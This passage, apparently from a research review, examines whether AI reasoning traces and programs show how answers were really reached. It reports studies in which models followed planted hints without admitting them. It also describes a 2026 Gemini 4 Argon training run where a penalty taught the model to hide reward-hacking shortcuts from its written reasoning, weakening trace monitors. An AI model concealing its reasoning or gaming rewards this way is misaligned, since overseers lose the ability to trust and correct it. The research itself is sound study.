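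Models do worse on longer and harder material. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 81.6% of an agent's steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that on Hard2Verify, a human-marked collection of open-ended problems, the strongest models trained to score steps reached between 0.35 and 0.60 out of 1 on a balanced measure of accuracy.

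Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check physics solutions without giving them the right answer. The models averaged 64% when scored only on whether they noticed an error, with faulty and sound solutions counted equally. Guessing would score 50%. The models ranged from fairly weak ones to Claude Fable 5, so the average understates what the best can do.

Some apparent failures to locate an error come from different rules about what counts as one. *LeanPRM* trains its checker to flag the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. During training, the number of flags placed before the step marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in rules explains most of its checker's shortfall on ProcessBench, but has not tested this.

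### Combining people and models

Yeadon and colleagues got their labels from both people and models. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 marked all of them and defended its choices against objections from GPT-5.5, which also marked solutions independently.

The physicists and the models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% for random choices. The models matched the physicists about as often as the annotators in the pilot had matched one another, although the two sets of solutions were different.

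The lead author then settled the disagreements with help from other models, without seeing whether a person or a model had proposed each label. This is a sensible way to produce labels, but it can't show whether people and models find errors better together than alone, because there was no independent record of where the errors were.

The author decided 42 of the 237 labels, including 16 of the 24 for solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The labels therefore depend most on one person's judgement in the cases where users would have the least reason to look for a mistake, because the answer is correct.

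## Tests on models: are the displayed steps the ones that produced the answer?

Finding a faulty step is a good reason to doubt an answer only if that step helped produce the answer. Displayed steps are called faithful if they produced the answer. Researchers can test for faithfulness without users, and the results are very different for executed programs and written traces.

### Two places where the steps can fail

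The steps may not fit the question, or the answer may not follow from the steps. With a KoPL program, the answer does follow from the steps, because the computer gets it by running them. But the program may still not fit the question. A neural network wrote it, and the program doesn't record why the network chose "or" instead of "and".

A plain reasoning trace doesn't guarantee that the model read the question correctly or that the displayed steps produced the answer. The model may write sound steps and then give an answer it reached some other way.

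A program that doesn't fit the question can still return the right answer. Suppose the parser puts Belgium where France should be in the program for "How many countries share borders with both Germany and France?" Three countries border both Germany and Belgium: France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The program returns 3, which is correct, but it has counted the wrong set of countries. Anyone who checks the list it counted will see France there and know that something is wrong.

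Other faults leave the lists unchanged. If the parser omits the two steps that keep only countries, the program still finds Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland, because all the neighbours in the table were countries. The fault would show only on another question, such as how many countries border Bavaria, whose neighbours include Hesse and other German states.

This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know about Germany and France, but it does matter to someone who saves the program to reuse or takes the right answer as evidence that the parser interpreted the question correctly. It also matters in training, because rewarding only right answers encourages unsound programs as much as sound ones.

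### Translating the question and then running the program

Some systems combine the two forms by having a language model write the steps and a computer carry them out. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which a model translates the question into a formal language such as Python and a solver works out the answer. For the $80 coat with discounts of 25% and then 10%, the model might write 80 × 0.75 × 0.90, and the solver would return $54.

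This ensures that the answer comes from the displayed calculation. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the method was also more accurate than ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten test sets.

The translation can still be wrong. A model that adds the discounts together would write 80 × 0.65, and the computer would return $52. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses the same approach for logic problems, claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". When the formulation is wrong, the steps still produce the answer, but they solve a different problem.

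*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small translation errors can badly distort the result. It describes LINC, a system that translates the question several times and takes the most common answer. Repeating the translation should help with occasional errors, but not if the model misreads the question the same way most of the time.

The guarantee covers only the reasoning that the model leaves for the computer, and the model can do some of the work before it writes anything down. If it writes 80 × 0.675, the computer does calculate the right answer, but the reader can't see where 0.675 came from. In the extreme case, the program would just print 54. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that even with methods like this one, a model might reach its conclusion before writing out its reasoning.

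Many questions have no useful translation of this kind. A program can count neighbouring countries, but it can't easily determine whether a tutor's praise was sincere.

### Modules that didn't do what their names said

A neural module network looks like a KoPL program but uses small neural networks, called modules, instead of fixed functions. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a pair of photographs, it finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts both sets and compares the totals. People can inspect each module's output, so the design seems to offer the benefits of a step-by-step program for questions about pictures.

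Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether each module did its intended job. They gave the network correct programs so that parser errors couldn't affect the results. Experts marked what each module should have picked out in 536 examples.

The basic network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, but its modules had an F1 score of only 0.11 for picking out the right parts of the pictures. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the network could choose only from regions that other software had outlined. For the sentence about dogs, the network correctly answered "false", although its "find" module had missed one of the dogs.

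This happened because the network was trained only on final answers, so "find" didn't have to find every dog if the network could get the right answer some other way. The "count" module also had access to the pictures, so it could do other modules' work. In one example, the output of "find" was meaningless, yet "count" returned the correct number, three.

Another cause was that each word carried information from the rest of the sentence. In a picture of llamas, "find" selected none of them, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating.

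Subramanian and colleagues gave the network a simpler "count" module with no access to the pictures, trained "find" and "filter" on labelled examples, and removed information from neighbouring words. Together, these changes raised the modules' score substantially, to 0.47, and lowered accuracy slightly, to 68.7%. However, a user inspecting the modules would still often have seen the wrong objects.

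KoPL avoids this problem because its functions are fixed code. Its And function, for example, always returns the members that two sets share. The problem could occur in any program that uses a language model for some of its steps. A step called "keep the negative reviews" may keep something else, and its name would then mislead the reader about where the error is.

### Cutting and altering a written trace

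Researchers can test a written trace by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the model's traces were three to six sentences long.

Researchers first cut each trace short at different points and asked the model for its answer. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

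They also put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. In one problem, the written step clearly affected the answer. The problem was about a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the choices, so it picked 4.67%.

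The model probably didn't need the trace for the science questions, since it scored 96% on the easiest set with or without one. A reader who found a mistake in such a trace would have learned little about the answer. Similarly, *ReasoningFlow* found that most errors in much longer traces had no effect on the final answer.

A trace that doesn't change the answer may still accurately describe how the model reached it, because the model might have gone through the same steps internally before writing them down. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's internal reasoning, so tests like these can rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but can't prove that a trace is faithful.

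They did rule out two other explanations for that model. Replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the model wasn't just benefiting from extra time to compute. Rewording the trace made little difference, so the model probably wasn't encoding hidden information in its choice of words.

Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. This pattern may not hold for current reasoning models, whose developers train them to work through problems in long traces.

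One way to make the answer depend more on the steps is to split the question and have the model answer each part separately. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), inserting a mistake into the steps changed the answer most often when models had used this method. A model that sees only one part of the question is less able to fit its reasoning to a conclusion it has already reached.

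### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. They ask the question with and without the hint, which might be a note that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint probably influenced the answer, and a faithful trace should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Lanham and colleagues, Turpin's team gave models example questions with a built-in bias. The models' answers followed the bias, but their traces contained other reasons and no mention of it.

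*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five kinds of hint, added as text, changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, about a third of the attempts.

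Young used two methods to measure how often the models acknowledged these hints. In the main method, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. The second method first searched the traces for keywords, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. It sent only the traces without a match to a panel of language models.

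| Hint | Cases where it changed the answer | Acknowledged, main method | Acknowledged, word search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
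| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With the main method, the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently better or worse.

These rates are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, and Young suggests this is partly because the new hints were more explicit. The model may also have changed, and the judges used different criteria.

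Even within Young's study, the results depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. Models acknowledged an expert's opinion 97.3% of the time by word search, but only 53.9% by the other method, in which a judge looked for an admission that the answer depended on the hint. A likely reason is that a model can mention the expert, say it will work out the answer itself, and then choose the expert's answer anyway. The word search would count that as an acknowledgement, but the judge might not. Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, yet by word search the expert's opinion was the hint they acknowledged most.

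Some of the answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since models sometimes switch answers when the wording around a question changes. Young also moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, and the model switched to it in only 186 cases. If a similar number of the 650 cases in the table's first row were chance switches, and their traces correctly didn't give the hint as the reason, the true rate for that row would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The rate is low either way, but the exact figure is very uncertain.

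The hints in these tests were wrong, but a hint in ordinary use may be right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. If other models behave the same way, a user could see a right answer with a convincing derivation and not know that the model took the answer from the prompt.

People who read only the final response are even less likely to learn about a hint. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

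Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they know. A simpler reading is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, so many responses may have contained little explanation. Either way, the user wouldn't see the reference to the hint, and many chat services show only a summary of the trace.

### Traces that help without describing the problem

Writing a trace can make a model more accurate even if the trace has nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch to find paths through 900-square mazes. Each training example included the correct path.

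One model learned from mazes and paths alone. A second also learned from traces of A*, a standard search algorithm. The traces recorded which squares A* had examined and how far each was from the start. A third model learned from the same traces, shuffled so that each maze came with the trace for a different maze.

| Training | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| No traces | 10.0% | – |
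| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on shuffled traces did at least as well as the one trained on correct traces, although none of its correct paths came with a valid search of the maze it was solving. The difference was much larger for a second set of models on mazes with a more open, cave-like layout, where training on shuffled traces led to 89.1% correct paths, compared with 56.2% for correct traces.

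A trace can therefore improve a model's answers without explaining them. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests that such a model may benefit from following a consistent pattern, whatever the pattern means.

These results don't show that all reasoning traces are meaningless. The researchers deliberately taught one model to write irrelevant traces, which isn't how developers train commercial models. The maze models also had fewer than 400 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 symbols. Lanham and colleagues' model did worse on algebra when it had to use dots instead of a written trace, so the content of that trace did matter.

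Even in the mazes, the model trained on correct traces usually wrote a valid trace when it found the right path. It did so less reliably on problems unlike those in its training. In a separate test with less training data, the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest. A single illegal operation makes the whole trace invalid, and longer traces have more chances to contain one.

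Further training that rewarded only correct paths didn't reliably improve the traces. For the model already trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes, this training raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A user who judged that model by its traces would have thought it was getting worse.

### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

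Developers could try to make traces more trustworthy by penalising models for bad reasoning. But a model might then learn to leave that reasoning out of the trace while still acting on it.

Google described an accidental example when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details. In a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

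Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, so the reasoning alone could have suggested success. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change.

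This was one small run, and Google didn't use it to make any released model. At the end of the run, most shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning, so a reader could have caught them. But the reader would have missed a much larger share than at the start.

The same thing could happen if a company trained a model to write reasoning that users rate highly. People dislike seeing guesses and shortcuts, so the model might learn to leave them out. Its traces would then read better but be less useful for finding errors.

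### Judging a trace as an argument

A trace can be useful without being faithful. A published proof rarely records how the mathematician found it, yet other mathematicians can check it. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) notes that people's explanations can also omit crucial steps or aim mainly to convince others. On this view, a reader should treat the trace as an argument for the answer and ignore where the trace came from.

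A reader can use the displayed steps to decide whether to accept a particular answer, as long as they can check every step and the steps are enough to settle the question. If a trace correctly applies the coat's two discounts in turn, the coat costs $54, even if the model got that answer from a hint.

Checking the displayed steps works less well when the reader can't follow them, since people can find a trace persuasive without being able to check it. It also works less well for questions that require weighing evidence. Suppose a model recommends a medical treatment because the prompt mentioned that a professor favours it, and then lists three true points in its favour. A reader who checked each point would find it true, but the model may have left out a stronger point against the treatment. A reader who knew about the professor's influence would have a reason to look for what was missing.

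A bad argument doesn't prove the answer wrong, either, as the faulty physics solutions with right answers showed. Someone who finds an error has less reason to believe the answer but may still need to solve the problem to check it.

Faithfulness matters much more when people want to predict what the model will do next. Someone who reads a derivation that leaves out the professor's opinion would expect the model to give the same answer without it. In all 10,276 of Young's cases, the model had given a different answer without the hint, so a trace that omitted the hint would have led the reader to the wrong prediction, even if its steps looked reasonable.

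Traces may not have to be perfectly faithful to help people monitor a model. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that incomplete traces can still help if they are often informative about harmful behaviour. Google's training run fits that argument, because most of the shortcuts were still visible. But it also shows that training can make traces less informative, so a monitor that works for one version of a model might not work for the next.

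Faithfulness also matters for repair. If a user changes "or" to "and" in a KoPL program and runs it again, the computer uses the new step. The edit corrects the program but not the parser, which may make the same mistake on the next question.

A model that continues from a corrected step in a written trace may use the correction, as Lanham and colleagues' model used the altered percentage in the television problem, or it may give the answer it would have given without the correction. If the model was actually following a professor's mistaken opinion in the prompt, the user would probably do better to delete that opinion than to edit the reasoning.
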